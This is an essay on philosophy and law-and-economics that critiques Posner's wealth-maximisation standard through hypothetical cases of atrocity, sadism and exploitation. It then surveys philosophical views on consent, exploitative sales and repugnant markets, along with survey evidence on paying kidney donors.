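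Hanson's position is different because, as he repeats in *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy*, he does not offer his view as a moral standard. He can therefore reject the first premise and still call the killing efficient. But Caplan complained that Hanson would *advise* genocide, and giving advice is also an act. An economist who helped six trillion Nazis organise a massacre would share responsibility for it, whether he called his plan right or only efficient.

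Hanson also objects to exceptions on practical grounds, because they could damage economists' reputation for neutrality. Caplan replied on Econlib (2009) that Hanson had no evidence from psychology or politics that this kind of consistency persuades anyone. A commenter there suggested that economists should say efficiency offers little guidance in such extreme cases. This seems a better policy even on Hanson's terms, since a town that wants advice about a road is unlikely to trust an economist less for refusing to help with massacres.

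### Saying that atrocities do not pay

Posner answered the objection about slavery mainly by denying that slavery is efficient. Slaves have little reason to work hard, so their owner has to pay for supervision. Suppose a free worker produces $25,000 worth of goods a year. As a slave he produces only $20,000, and his owner spends $6,000 on guards. Slavery then yields $14,000 and freedom yields $25,000, so anyone who wants to maximise wealth should free him.

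But the result depends on the figures. If the work is easy to watch, the owner might spend only $4,000 on guards and force the slave to work such long hours that he produces $32,000. Slavery then yields $28,000. The slave still wants to be free, but he has no money to offer for his freedom. Posner therefore had good reason to concede in 1985 that the standard does not always condemn slavery.

Even when the figures favour freedom, they explain poorly what is wrong with slavery. If slavery were wrong because guards are expensive, a cheaper lock would make it less wrong. Faith Heuristic had expected economists to say that slaves could never be the "least cost avoider", meaning the party who can prevent a loss most cheaply. In his post about the misreadings, Caplan says that this answer already accepts the troubling implication, because it grants that slavery would be justified if slaves were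 the least cost avoider.

Bill Woolsey makes a broader version of the reply in a comment on the economist Scott Sumner's blog. Hardly anyone would want to live under a system for choosing scapegoats, because they or someone they love might be chosen later. If we count everyone's fear, a policy of permitting massacres looks much more expensive than a single massacre. This is a serious point when victims are chosen at random, but it is weaker when the persecutors choose them by religion or ancestry, because most people then know they are safe.

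The reply about supervision does not apply to Hannibal, since he does not want the orphans to work. It also fails in the torture case, where the concern about cost supports the cruelty.

### Doubting the examples

Many economists think theories should not be tested on such strange cases. In *Counterintuitive intuitions* (2006), John Quiggin complains that philosophers invent a situation in which, say, pushing people onto railway tracks has good consequences, and then treat people's reactions to it as informative. One of Caplan's commenters compares the Nazi example to criticising a bridge because it would collapse if gravity were ten times stronger.

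Caplan answers that strange examples are like laboratory experiments. A physicist creates unusual conditions to isolate one factor, and a philosopher does the same in imagination. Whether such examples are fair tests depends on what the defender claims. A rule of thumb for town planners, like a bridge, needs to work only in the conditions it will meet, but a claim about what makes acts right must also hold in imagined cases. Posner's original proposal was a claim of this kind, so Caplan's examples are fair tests of it, though they may be unfair to someone who only wants to use cost-benefit analysis on roads.

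In *Does Bryan Caplan believe in free trade?* (2009), Sumner shares Caplan's judgement about the Nazis but doubts that it teaches us anything about policy. He divides the numbers by a million and changes the example to flu shots, which save six million people from a week of flu but kill six people whom nobody can identify in advance. He finds this a much harder question.

Sumner's example may help Caplan more than it helps Sumner. A million people still gain for each person who dies, but the case is no longer shocking. The difference is that nobody wants the six to die, and nobody has picked them out for their religion or ancestry, as Sumner notes. People who react differently to the two cases seem to care about these features, which a sum of dollar values leaves out.

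Sumner also asks for a real policy, from any country or period, that passes the test and still shocks us. His challenge concerns total happiness, but it can also be applied to the dollar total. According to the audience member who commented on Caplan's post, Caplan suggested during the debate that censoring atheists in a mostly religious society might qualify. Another candidate is laws against homosexual acts, which many American states still had when Posner wrote *Overcoming Law*. Nobody has calculated the total for either policy, so neither meets Sumner's demand for a clear case. But to pass the test, either policy needs only a large majority with mild feelings, which is common.

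The Nazi example also works with far fewer than trillions of people. Sixty million supporters paying a little over $10,000 each could outbid the $600 billion that Caplan assigns to the victims. If the persecutors first took the victims' property, as the real Nazis did, and left them able to offer only $1,000 each, the victims' total would fall to $6 billion. Sixty million supporters could then outbid them at $101 each, so robbing the victims first would make killing them look more efficient.

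### Starting from plain cases

Caplan proposes reasoning about ethics from specific cases instead. He says (2009) that he has been an ethical intuitionist, someone who thinks we can know some moral truths directly, since Huemer converted him when he was an undergraduate. In the debate, he began by claiming that it would be wrong to walk over and punch Hanson, and probably anyone else in the room, though not if Hanson had agreed to a boxing match. From cases like this, he concluded that it is normally wrong to start using violence or to take people's property without their consent.

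Caplan says "normally" because he allows exceptions when there is a good enough reason. For example, everyone in the room was breathing carbon dioxide onto other people without permission, but they would die if they stopped. He thinks the fact that most people want to rob someone is a very bad reason to do it. Economists can help check the reasons people give, such as a politician's claim that a ban on Japanese imports will save the American economy.

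Sumner doubts that this method gives sensible answers about trade. In Sumner's example, importing Barbie dolls puts 1,000 workers in South Carolina out of work, which does $100,000 of harm to each, and saves 60 million buyers $2 each. The $120 million gain exceeds the $100 million loss, so a cost-benefit analyst would allow the imports, but someone who compared a ruined family with a slightly cheaper doll might well oppose them. Woolsey replied that a principle of self-ownership also permits the imports, since the workers have no right to make anyone buy their dolls. This answers Sumner's example, but it relies on a general principle about rights as well as on a reaction to the case.

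Another difficulty is that people find different things obvious. A reader made this objection when Caplan (2024) republished his opening statement in *The Caplan-Hanson Debate*. Caplan starts with the example of a punch and ends up close to libertarianism, but someone who started with a rich man ignoring a starving neighbour might end up defending taxes to feed the poor. Caplan can say that the neighbour's hunger is a good enough reason to override property rights, but he has no method for deciding how good a reason has to be.

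Hanson's deeper objection is that moral intuitions contain many errors. In *Why Health Is Not Special* (2002), he compares choosing a moral principle to fitting a curve to points on a graph, where the points are our judgements about particular cases. A curve that bends to pass close to every point is best if the points are accurate, but if they are unreliable it will reproduce their errors, so a simpler curve is better. He argues in *Minimal Morality* that moral judgements are unreliable because they change with the wording of a question and differ between people and cultures. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has similarly suggested that some firm moral beliefs may come from mental shortcuts that sometimes produce errors.

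This is a good reason to be cautious about intuitions, but it does not support efficiency in particular. "Do not kill people because others will pay for it" is also a simple principle. And even a simple curve should pass close to the points we trust most, which surely include the judgement that the Holocaust was wrong. In *Caplan-Hanson Debate Redux?*, Caplan asked why Hanson was so humble about his knowledge of facts and so confident in a single moral principle. If our moral judgements are as unreliable as Hanson believes, he should doubt the principle as well. Hanson's warning has more force in disputes about a new road or a smoky factory, where sensible people disagree and Caplan's method gives a judge much less to go on than an estimate of costs and benefits does.

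## Do limited budgets stop a cruel buyer?

Posner's main answer to the charge of cruelty was that, under wealth maximisation, a cruel person has to pay for what he wants. He gave it in *Utilitarianism, Economics and Legal Theory* (1979) and again on page 82 of *The Economics of Justice*. A sadist who wants to torture people must first buy their consent, and Posner expected these purchases to soon ruin all but the richest sadists.

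### The sadist and the utility monster

Posner was partly attacking utilitarianism. The philosopher Robert Nozick had imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gains far more utility from other people's sacrifices than they lose by making them. In a passage quoted in *Utility Monsters*, a comic blog post, Nozick says that utilitarian theory seems to require that we all "be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Posner used the name for a person who enjoys tormenting others more than they suffer from it. He also gave a milder example, in which one man spends his free time pulling the wings off flies and another feeds pigeons. If the first man enjoys himself more, and the flies' suffering is negligible, a consistent utilitarian has to rate him above the second.

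Suppose a sadist would gain 100 units of happiness from tormenting a woman who would lose 60. A utilitarian who counts all pleasures alike would see a net gain of 40, whether or not the sadist has any money. Under Posner's standard, the sadist needs the woman's agreement. If he has $10,000 and she would accept no less than $50,000, the torment would reduce total value by at least $40,000. If his enjoyment of cruelty doubled, the utilitarian's net gain would rise to 140, but he would still have only $10,000 to offer her.

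Hammond quotes Posner's claim that the monster has to pay his victims "whatever compensation they demand", and agrees that this protects people who can exercise their rights. Hammond applies this claim to the philosopher Alan Donagan's example of a family that would be happier if someone quietly killed a disagreeable old grandfather. Posner thought that a utilitarian could hardly object if nobody found out. If the killer has to buy the grandfather's consent first, the grandfather can refuse. Hammond adds that Posner is criticizing Bentham's kind of utilitarianism, and that other versions don't count pleasure in cruelty.

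Posner also pointed out that a sadist who earned his money in a market has already benefited other people by the time he can afford a victim. Some sadists inherit their money, but Posner regarded an heir's spending as a delayed part of what the original earner could have consumed. That may be fair accounting, but it gives the heir's victims no reason to mind less, because they gain nothing from the work that earned the money.

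The reply that limited budgets stop a cruel buyer assumes that each victim owns the right not to be harmed and may name any price for it or refuse to sell. If both assumptions hold and the victims are not desperate for money, the reply works well, because most people would demand far more to undergo torture than most sadists could pay.

### Rich buyers and poor sellers

Posner made an exception for the richest sadists, and how large it is depends on what their victims would accept. A sadist with $1 million can buy 5 victims if each accepts $200,000, or 200 victims if each accepts $5,000.

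A woman with savings might demand $200,000 to undergo a severe beating. If she had no savings and needed medicine for her child, she might accept $5,000. The beating would hurt just as much, so her lower price reflects how badly she needs money. Competition can also lower the price, because a buyer can turn away anyone who asks for more than the next desperate person. *On Cesco's Behalf* (2016), a student's blog post about Posner's sadist, describes a hypothetical society in which some people are poor enough to sell themselves to rich people who want to kill.

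A very rich sadist need not run out of money. If he has $1 billion and earns 5 per cent a year on it, he has $50 million a year to spend. At $5,000 each, he could buy 10,000 victims every year without spending any of the original $1 billion.

Whatever one thinks of the victim's consent, a purchase adds to total value whenever the buyer would pay more than the victim would accept. If he would pay up to $8,000 to beat her and she would accept $5,000, the surplus is $3,000, the same as for a sofa they valued at those amounts. His budget limits how many people he can hurt, but it gives no reason to think that hurting the ones he can afford is wrong. Budgets also limit kind people in the same way, such as an aunt who wants to buy her niece's medicine but doesn't have the money.

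### Who holds the right?

Posner's reply protects whoever holds the right to refuse, and that may not be the person in danger. Hammond asks whether young children must rely on parents who may be "callous and mercenary", and whether animals must wait for a humane society to buy them from a cruel owner. Caplan's orphans also depend on someone else to refuse, because Hannibal pays the slave trader, who is free to name his price.

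Other people may care enough to pay for the victim's safety. A reader commenting on another student's post, *Monsters, Markets, and Running Over Children (Efficiently!)* (2026), points out that their offers count too, but that a poor child's family and community are likely to be poor as well. Even well-off strangers may fail to raise the money. Posner noted that relieving poverty also benefits people who care about the poor but give nothing. A rescue likewise benefits strangers who care about the victim but don't pay, so each has some reason to wait for the others, while a sadist who wants a victim for himself has no such reason.

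Suppose Nina has $3,000 and no credit, and a sadist would spend his entire $10,000 to beat her. If Nina holds the right to decide whether she is beaten, she refuses to sell it and is safe. If her employer holds that right and cares only about money, he sells it to the sadist, because Nina cannot offer more than $3,000. She dreads the beating equally in both cases, but the outcome depends on whether she is selling the right or has to buy it. Posner himself observed that wealth limits what people can offer, but their asking price may be infinite.

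Posner accepted the same consequence for slavery, and called the outcome efficient whether the man or his master owned the man's labour at the start. His remedy was to give each right first to the person likely to value it most, who for a body or a working life is normally its "natural" owner. He saw the difficulty of borrowing against future earnings as a further reason to do this, since a natural owner who started without the right might be unable to buy it back even from someone who valued it less.

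This advice would protect Nina only if she counts as the person who values her safety most. If we compare what each would offer for the right, the sadist wins by $10,000 to $3,000. If we compare what each would demand to give it up, Nina wins, because the sadist might sell a right to beat her for $12,000, while she would not sell her safety for any sum. We cannot use wealth maximisation to choose between these comparisons, because each gives a different answer about who values the right more. Most of us would choose the second because we already think that Nina's body is hers.

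A defender might propose using everybody's asking price, so that poverty never counts against anyone. This would help Nina against the sadist who would sell for $12,000. But another sadist might refuse any sum to give up his right to beat her, and then both asking prices would be infinite and we could not subtract one from the other. The proposal also gives great power to stubborn people. A fanatic who would accept no payment to put up with a neighbour's religion would have an infinite claim against that religion.

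Posner tried to show that some starting points lead to the same result. Dworkin had imagined a slave, Agatha, owned by Sir George, and Posner replied that she should be free from the start if she could produce more as a free woman. Suppose Sir George makes $18,000 a year from Agatha's work after paying for her keep. If she were free and worked the same hours, she would have $20,000 a year left after her living costs, because she would work better. She could pay Sir George $18,000 a year for her freedom and keep $2,000. Since she would end up free either way, the law might as well free her at once and avoid the bargaining.

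Hammond answers that Agatha may want to be free so that she can rest. If she worked half the hours, she would have less than $10,000 left after her living costs and could not match what Sir George makes from her. Hammond says Posner's argument works only for very industrious slaves. It would also do little for Nina, who may not be any more productive if she is safe from beatings.

In another of Posner's examples, a toothpaste company has a photographer follow a man with dazzling teeth, then uses a picture of his smile in an advertisement without asking him. New York's highest court once held that this sort of use violated no legal right. Posner thought the ruling economically mistaken, but saw nothing contradictory or absurd in giving the right to someone other than the man. On his view, people own rights over themselves because this arrangement increases wealth. The reply to the sadist needs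 a firmer basis for rights, since it assumes the victim already has the right to refuse.

### Outbidding a child

A cruel buyer can also harm people without violating their rights, by buying something they need. Posner gave the example of pituitary extract, a scarce substance that doctors gave some children to help them grow. A poor family wants it for a child who will otherwise remain extremely short, and a rich family wants it for a child of normal height who would like to be a few inches taller. If the extract goes to the highest bidder, the rich family gets it. Posner accepted that it is more valuable to the rich family, in his sense of value, although it would bring more happiness to the poor one.

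Instead of the rich family, the other bidder could be a neighbour who hates the poor family. The family can raise $20,000 for the extract, and he bids $25,000 so that he can pour it down the sink while the child watches. Nobody has touched the child or taken anything the family owned, so he doesn't need their consent. If no one else is affected, selling to him produces $5,000 more value than selling to them.

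If the family already owned the extract, they might refuse to sell it for $25,000 or any other sum. Their limit is $20,000 only because they have to buy it. Posner's point that money limits cruel people is true here too, since the neighbour could not bid $1 billion, but he needs only a little more money than the family to outbid them.

### When nobody has to pay

Posner did not always require a sale. Where bargaining is too costly, he let a court estimate what the two sides would have agreed to. In one example, smoke from a factory lowers the value of nearby houses by $2 million, and the factory could stop the damage only by moving, at a cost of $3 million. The factory stays, and the homeowners lose their case. They do not receive the compensation they demand, even though Posner says their unhappiness may exceed the happiness of the factory's shareholders.

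Posner worried that this reasoning might support segregation. Courts sometimes treat a funeral parlour as a nuisance because it reminds the neighbours of death and lowers the value of their land. Prejudiced people might be similarly upset by Jewish or black neighbours, and if land values fell by more than the minority would pay to stay, some form of segregation would increase wealth. Posner thought it unlikely that segregating or expelling a productive group would make a society richer overall, but this is a prediction about the size of the gains and losses.

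In the same article, Posner said that if Nazi Germany had wanted to get rid of the Jews, it would have had to buy them out. That would have protected anyone who refused to sell. In his example about prejudiced neighbours, however, the minority has to pay to stay. Suppose 50 minority families could each offer $4,000, and 1,000 neighbours would each lose $300 in land value if the families stayed. The families could offer $200,000 in total, which is less than the neighbours' total loss of $300,000. If the families instead had the right to stay and refused to sell it at any price, the neighbours' $300,000 would be irrelevant.

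Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, the winners never have to pay at all. Hammond notes that Posner seems to have thought this test equivalent to his own standard. If n people would each pay p dollars for an act of cruelty, and its m victims would each pay q dollars to prevent it, the net value is:

W = np − mq

The cruelty passes the test whenever np > mq. This is equivalent to n ÷ m > q ÷ p, which means that the ratio of buyers to victims is greater than the ratio of each victim's offer to each buyer's.

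Suppose a company wants to broadcast the humiliation of a man who could pay at most $3,000 to prevent it. If each viewer would pay $2, an audience of 1,501 would outbid him. Caplan's imaginary Nazis pass the test in the same way. A limit on what each person can spend does little to stop a crowd, because each member needs to offer only a small sum.

A limited budget does little to stop a single sadist, because the standard counts what he would pay without making him pay it. If he would pay $10,000 to hurt Nina, and she can offer only $3,000 to stop him, hurting her on Monday meets the standard. On Tuesday he still has his $10,000 and can outbid another victim. An analyst who considered the whole week together would find that he could offer at most $10,000 for all his cruelties combined, but analysts usually judge decisions one at a time. If he had to buy each victim's consent, he would have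 less to spend on the next.

The figures change if q is the least a victim would accept instead of the most she could pay. If even one victim would refuse every payment, the total loss is infinite, and neither a crowd nor a billionaire could outbid her. She is protected because she starts with the right to refuse and her loss is measured by what she would demand, not because the buyer's budget is limited.

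### Can a poor person's dollar count for more?

Since Nina loses partly because she is poor, someone might suggest counting her dollars for more. Economists call the multiplier a distributional weight, and some governments use such weights in cost-benefit analysis. A common formula is:

weight = (average income ÷ own income)^η

The power η (eta) sets how strongly the weight responds to income. When η is 0, every dollar counts equally. A person with half the average income has a weight of 2 when η is 1, and 4 when η is 2. The usual reason for the formula is that an extra dollar matters less to people as they grow richer, and a larger η means it loses importance faster.

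Suppose that average income is $50,000 and η is 1. A sadist who earns $1 million would pay $50,000 to humiliate a poor man in public. The poor man earns $10,000 and could offer $1,000 to prevent it. The sadist wins easily if the amounts are unweighted, but the poor man wins once they are weighted. The table also shows what happens if the sadist is poor and the victim is rich.

| | Income | Offer | Weight | Weighted offer |
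|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich sadist | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | 0.05 | $2,500 |
| Poor victim | $10,000 | $1,000 | 5 | $5,000 |
| Poor sadist | $10,000 | $1,000 | 5 | $5,000 |
| Rich victim | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | 0.05 | $2,500 |

The rich victim's $50,000 would have beaten the poor sadist's $1,000 without weights, but weighting turns her offer into $2,500 and his into $5,000, so he wins. When η is 1, whoever offers the larger share of their income wins, regardless of who is cruel. Here the sadist offers 10 per cent and the victim offers 5 per cent.

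Changing η does not help. The poor person's weight is 100^η times the rich person's, and the rich person's offer is 50 times larger, so the poor person wins whenever 100^η is greater than 50, which happens when η is above about 0.85. Any η high enough to save the poor victim from the rich sadist therefore also lets the poor sadist defeat the rich victim. If η is lower, the rich person wins both times. The thresholds match exactly because both cases use the same incomes and offers. A rich victim who would pay $200,000 to avoid the humiliation would be safe at an η of 1, but only because of the size of her offer, which would also defeat a poor man's $1,000 offer for something kind.

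Weights make no difference between people with the same income. If everyone earns $50,000, every weight is 1, and a crowd of n sadists outbids m victims under the same condition as before, np > mq. If a victim would pay $5,000 to avoid a humiliation and each spectator would pay $10 to watch it, 501 spectators are enough to outbid the victim.

In *Posner's Wealth Maximization for Welfare Maximization*, Ng (2016) separates efficiency from equality. On this approach, the analyst counts every dollar equally, and the government reduces inequality through general taxes and benefits. Redistribution would help Nina somewhat by giving her more money to protect herself and less reason to sell her safety cheaply. If she and the sadist each had $10,000, he could no longer outbid her by being richer. But two sadists offering $6,000 each could together outbid her, even if she offered everything she had.

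Weights also undo part of Posner's answer to the utility monster. Multiplying what a person would pay by the utility of an extra dollar converts it back into utility, so more accurate weights bring the total closer to a sum of utilities. In the example at the start, the sadist gained 100 units of utility and his victim lost 60. Posner could keep the sadist from winning because the sadist had only $10,000 to offer. With accurate weights, his limited budget no longer counts against him, and a formula that adjusts only for income doesn't account for his cruelty.

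## Does the victim's consent make an exploitative sale acceptable?

A victim who owns the right not to be harmed may still sell it. In an example from the discussion of budgets, a mother with no savings, here called Rosa, would accept $5,000 to be beaten because her child needs medicine, and a sadist would pay up to $8,000. She knows what will happen, nobody threatens her, and she would rather have the beating and the medicine than neither. If they agree on $5,000 and nobody else is affected, the sale is a Pareto improvement.

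People who object often say that the sadist exploits Rosa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. The advantage has to be unfair because a chess player can take advantage of a weak defence without wronging her opponent. Some exploitation, such as slavery, plainly harms its victim. Rosa's case is harder because she prefers the sale to no sale.

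### How an exploitative deal can benefit both sides

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer drew attention to such cases in *Exploitation* (1996). Suppose a hiker lost in the desert will die without water, and the only person she meets charges her $1,000 for a bottle. She is much better off for buying it, but if a fair price was $2, she is also $998 worse off than she should have been. On Wertheimer's account, she can complain only that the deal is worse than a fair sale, because it is better for her than no sale.

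That comparison doesn't matter to someone who judges by total wealth. Suppose the hiker has $1 million and would give all of it for the water, while the bottle is worth nothing to its owner. As with the car in Posner's example, the price only decides how they split the $1 million surplus, so wealth maximisation gives no reason to prefer $2 to $1,000. Nor does the value of voluntary exchange, since she agrees to both prices.

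It is hard to say what makes the higher price unfair, because an unequal split of the surplus can seem unfair in one case and not in another. The Encyclopedia describes a worker who produces $10 of value an hour, needs $2 to subsist and receives $3, so her employer keeps $7 of the $8 surplus. That looks unfair because the employer's share is so much larger. But the hiker who pays $1,000 for water keeps 99.9 per cent of the surplus, and she does not seem to be exploiting the seller.

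Wertheimer proposed comparing the price with what the good would sell for in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side could exploit the other's ignorance or special vulnerability. If several people were selling water at the same spot in the desert, the price would soon drop to a few dollars. John Locke held a similar view in the seventeenth century. He thought a merchant could charge the going rate for corn in a town close to famine, but could not charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sold for £100.

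This test gives the right answer about the hiker, but it may not help Rosa. If many desperate people offered to be beaten, competition among them could push the price below $5,000, and the sadist could say that he had overpaid. Kuyumcuoğlu reports in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that the philosopher Ruth Sample finds Wertheimer's criterion conservative. Wertheimer himself allowed that a price could be free of exploitation without being just.

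Other philosophers focus more on why the seller is in a weak position. Sample and Jeremy Snyder think exploiters treat another person's unmet basic needs as a chance to profit when they ought to help. Hillel Steiner thinks exploitation requires an earlier injustice. On his view, the sadist exploits Rosa if her price is low because someone stole her savings, but not if she is poor through bad luck alone. Robert Goodin replies that people have a duty to protect the vulnerable, whatever made them vulnerable. To choose between these views, we need to know what people owed Rosa before she and the sadist began to bargain.

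### The case for allowing the sale

The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski defend a wide freedom to buy and sell in *Markets Without Limits* (2016). Their central principle is that if you may do something for free, you may do it for money. Killing someone for nothing is also wrong, so payment is not what makes contract killing wrong. They grant that people can run a market badly, for example by lying to customers. Their remedy is to change how the market works, including who pays, how much and in what form.

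They also argue that banning a sale because the seller is poor makes her situation worse. A ban removes the option Rosa thought best and leaves her with the ones she had already rejected, without giving her any money for the medicine her child still needs. The philosopher Allen Wood, who considers exploitation a real wrong, also warned that interference could leave a vulnerable person with "an even worse fate than being exploited".

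Philosophers have turned this thought into a general principle called the non-worseness claim. Under this principle, if one person has a right not to deal with another at all, a deal that benefits them both, with full consent and no harm to outsiders, cannot be morally worse than no deal. Suppose a man drives a truckload of generators to a town after a hurricane and sells them at three times the usual price, while his neighbour stays at home. People call the driver a price gouger and say nothing about the neighbour, although only the driver has done the town any good.

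Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the claim, and *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* notes that Wertheimer himself rejected it. One reply is that some duties begin only when people choose to deal with each other. I need not hire a gardener, but if I hire one I must not cheat him, even if he would rather be cheated a little than have no job. One could also accept the claim and conclude that staying at home was worse than it looked. Perhaps anyone with $8,000 to spare who knows about Rosa's child ought to buy the medicine and ask for nothing in return.

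Whether a buyer acts wrongly is also a different question from whether anyone should stop him. Wertheimer called the seriousness of the wrong its "moral weight" and the reasons it gives people to act its "moral force". *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* defends the view that an employer can wrong his workers through a deal that other people should still allow. So even if Brennan and Jaworski are right about bans, their argument shows only that the law should permit the sale, and the sadist may still be doing something terrible.

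Some restrictions don't take away the seller's best option. Suppose the law requires anyone who buys the right to beat someone to pay at least $7,000. The sadist would still buy, because he values the beating at $8,000, and Rosa would get $2,000 more. If the minimum were $9,000, he would refuse and she would get nothing. Wertheimer defended similar limits on price for cases where one side has a monopoly, such as the owner of the only boat near a drowning swimmer. Wood also pointed to redistribution. If the state gives Rosa the medicine, she can turn the sadist down without a law forbidding the sale.

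### Weak agency and equal standing

Debra Satz, a philosopher at Stanford, argues in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010) that some markets are "noxious" even when the people in them agree to trade. She looks for four features. People may have weak agency, because they know too little about what they are agreeing to or someone else decides for them, as when parents send a child out to work. They may be so vulnerable that they accept almost any terms. The market may do extreme harm to individuals, and it may damage society by undermining people's ability to deal with each other as equals.

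Kidney sales show how the first three can occur together. Goyal and colleagues, in *Economic and Health Consequences of Selling a Kidney in India* (2002), surveyed 305 people in Chennai who had sold a kidney, on average six years earlier. Ninety-six per cent had sold to pay off debts, and about three-quarters of that group were still in debt. Average family income had fallen by a third since the operation, 86 per cent said their health had got worse, and 79 per cent would not recommend selling. These people preferred to sell at the time, but many might have refused if they had known what would follow.

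The survey had no comparison group of similar debtors who kept both kidneys, so some sellers might have become poorer anyway. The trade was also largely illegal, and sellers received less than they had been promised. Brennan and Jaworski can therefore argue that these people needed a better market, with honest payment and medical care afterwards.

Satz also argues that allowing one person to sell can change what other people are able to choose, a problem that regulation may not solve so easily. She cites the anthropologist Lawrence Cohen, who found that in parts of India where kidney selling was common, moneylenders began to treat a kidney as something they could press a debtor to sell. A woman who would never have sold hers may now find that nobody will lend to her without that security. A ban would restore her option to borrow without pledging a kidney, which she preferred to selling one.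 In a sum of dollar values, the lenders' gain from the worse terms would offset much of her loss.

The worry about equality is even harder to express in money. Suppose rich residents of a town regularly paid poor ones to be slapped in public. Each poor resident might reasonably accept, since the money is useful and one more slap hardly changes how people see the poor. After some years, though, the two groups may find it difficult to argue as equals at a council meeting. Satz thinks a democracy has reason to prevent this even if every slap was well paid. She does not conclude that the state should ban every noxious market, because a ban can drive the trade underground and make matters worse.

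### Coercion and corruption

In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), the philosopher Michael Sandel separates two objections to markets that people often confuse. The first, which he usually calls the fairness objection, is about coercion. A peasant who sells a kidney to feed his starving family agrees to the sale, but he is so poor that his agreement may not be truly voluntary. The second is about corruption. Sandel thinks buying and selling certain things degrades them by valuing them too little or in the wrong way.

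He applies both objections to an American charity that offers drug-addicted women $300 to be sterilised or to use long-term contraception. The coercion objection is that a woman desperate for her next dose cannot freely refuse the money. The corruption objection is that even if she chose freely, she and the charity would both be treating her ability to have children as a tool for making money.

Rosa's case changes if the seller is well off. Suppose a woman with savings agrees to the same beating for $200,000, which she wants for a bigger house. She isn't desperate, and the price is high, so it is hard to say the buyer coerces her or takes unfair advantage of her. Anyone who still objects must think that people should not buy and sell beatings at all. The same reasoning applies to gladiators who fight for high pay.

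Such an objection relies on a disputed view about the proper way to value a human body. Brennan and Jaworski answer that what a payment means depends largely on convention. A gift of cash is respectful in some cultures and insulting in others. They think we should change a convention that makes paying for kidneys seem degrading if patients die as a result.

This argument is persuasive about kidneys, because the operation is the same whether or not the donor is paid, and it can save a life. It is less persuasive about a beating, because the sadist is paying for the humiliation. By Brennan and Jaworski's principle, he may buy it only if it would be permissible to beat a willing person without payment. Some people would say it is permissible, like a boxing match, while others would say consent cannot excuse cruelty, and knowing how much he would pay cannot settle that disagreement.

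### Agreeing to what does one harm

In the examples so far, the seller had a sensible reason to agree, such as a sick child or a bigger house. The legal scholar Robin West questioned whether people always have such a reason in *Authority, Autonomy, and Choice* (1985). Posner thinks consent makes a transaction morally acceptable, a view that appeals partly because people usually agree to things they expect to be good for them. West compared the world Posner describes with the fiction of Franz Kafka, whose characters often agree to things that destroy them.

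In Kafka's story *A Hunger Artist*, a man makes his living by starving in a cage while people pay to watch. He agrees to the work, and even resents the manager who makes him stop after forty days. The crowd, the manager and the artist all get what they chose, and the artist eventually starves to death. West argued that if consent is all that matters, we can no longer call such an outcome bad. She wrote that good and evil mean nothing when the only question is whether people get "exactly what they think they want".

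Her explanation is that people sometimes consent because they want to submit to authority, or because they have come to think they deserve to suffer. A junior employee might work every weekend without pay because she cannot imagine refusing her boss. In the economist's sense she prefers to work, but her choice is poor evidence that the arrangement is good for her. It is also an odd example of autonomy, the other value consent is supposed to protect.

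In *The Ethical Significance of Free Choice* (1986), Posner objected to treating Kafka's stories as a guide to real markets. He had a point, because most people who buy shoes or take a job are not like the hunger artist. A judge who ignored consent whenever he suspected a submissive motive would also have frightening power over other people's lives. But West's argument doesn't require such characters to be common. If even a few people agree out of fear or self-hatred to be harmed, their consent alone cannot make the harm acceptable, and a buyer looking for victims has good reason to seek them out.

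### How the public judges paid kidney donation

Kidney sales are also one of the few trades that look exploitative and have been studied in large experiments. In *Paying for Kidneys*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019) surveyed 2,666 American residents, recruited to match the adult population by age, sex, education and ethnicity. Each respondent read about the current system, in which paying donors is illegal, and about one of eight alternatives. The alternatives differed in how much the donor received ($30,000 or $100,000), in what form (cash or a noncash form such as tuition vouchers), and who paid (a public agency or the patient who received the kidney).

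Respondents then chose between the two systems five times. Each time they had to assume a different number of transplants under the paid system, from no increase to enough to meet the whole annual need. On average, 57 per cent supported payment even if it produced no extra transplants, and about 70 per cent supported it if every patient who needed a kidney would get one.

The averages conceal sharp disagreement. About 46 per cent favoured payment at every level and 21 per cent opposed it at every level. Another 18 per cent opposed payment at first but favoured it when the promised increase was large enough. Only this last group clearly weighed moral objections to payment against the number of people it would help.

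Support depended much more on who paid than on how much they paid. If a public agency paid, support rose from 64 per cent if there were no extra transplants to 77 per cent if there were enough to meet the whole need. If patients paid, it rose from 49 to 63 per cent. Raising the payment from $30,000 to $100,000 did not significantly change support, which is surprising if people mainly fear that donors will get too little.

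To find out why, Elias and colleagues asked about half of the respondents to rate the systems on six moral questions, including whether they exploited donors, respected human dignity and treated patients fairly. The main complaint about letting patients pay was that it would be unfair to them, presumably because richer patients could buy kidneys that poorer ones could not. These respondents objected less to Rosa's position as a seller than to treatment depending on who could pay. About 30 per cent of those asked said that the *current* system exploits donors at least moderately, even though it pays them nothing.

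Hypothetical choices have no consequences for participants, so the researchers added a real one. They offered each participant an extra dollar for permission to donate another dollar to a foundation. For most participants, this was a foundation that supports wider compensation for donors. Of those who had opposed payment at every level, 21.4 per cent authorised a gift to that foundation, compared with 42.9 per cent of the rest. This suggests that many opponents meant what they said. But more than half of the others also turned down the dollar, so people must have had other reasons for refusing too.

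The results are better evidence about kidney sales than about sales in which the buyer pays to be cruel. A kidney sale saves a life, the price in the experiment was fixed and fairly high, and no respondent had to imagine a buyer who enjoyed the donor's pain.

### Repugnant transactions

The economist Alvin Roth (2007), in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, writes more broadly about trades that some people want to make and others want to prevent, which he calls repugnant transactions. In 1998, for example, Californians voted by 60 to 40 per cent to stop restaurants from selling horse meat. The law still allowed people to kill horses and use the meat in pet food. Voters objected to anyone eating it, including people who wanted to.

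Roth shows that such attitudes vary a good deal. Many societies once condemned life insurance and lending at interest, which most now accept. Opinion has moved the other way on indentured servitude, in which a person signs away several years of labour. Many Europeans paid for their passage to America this way, but American courts now read the constitutional ban on slavery as forbidding such contracts, even for someone who wants to sign.

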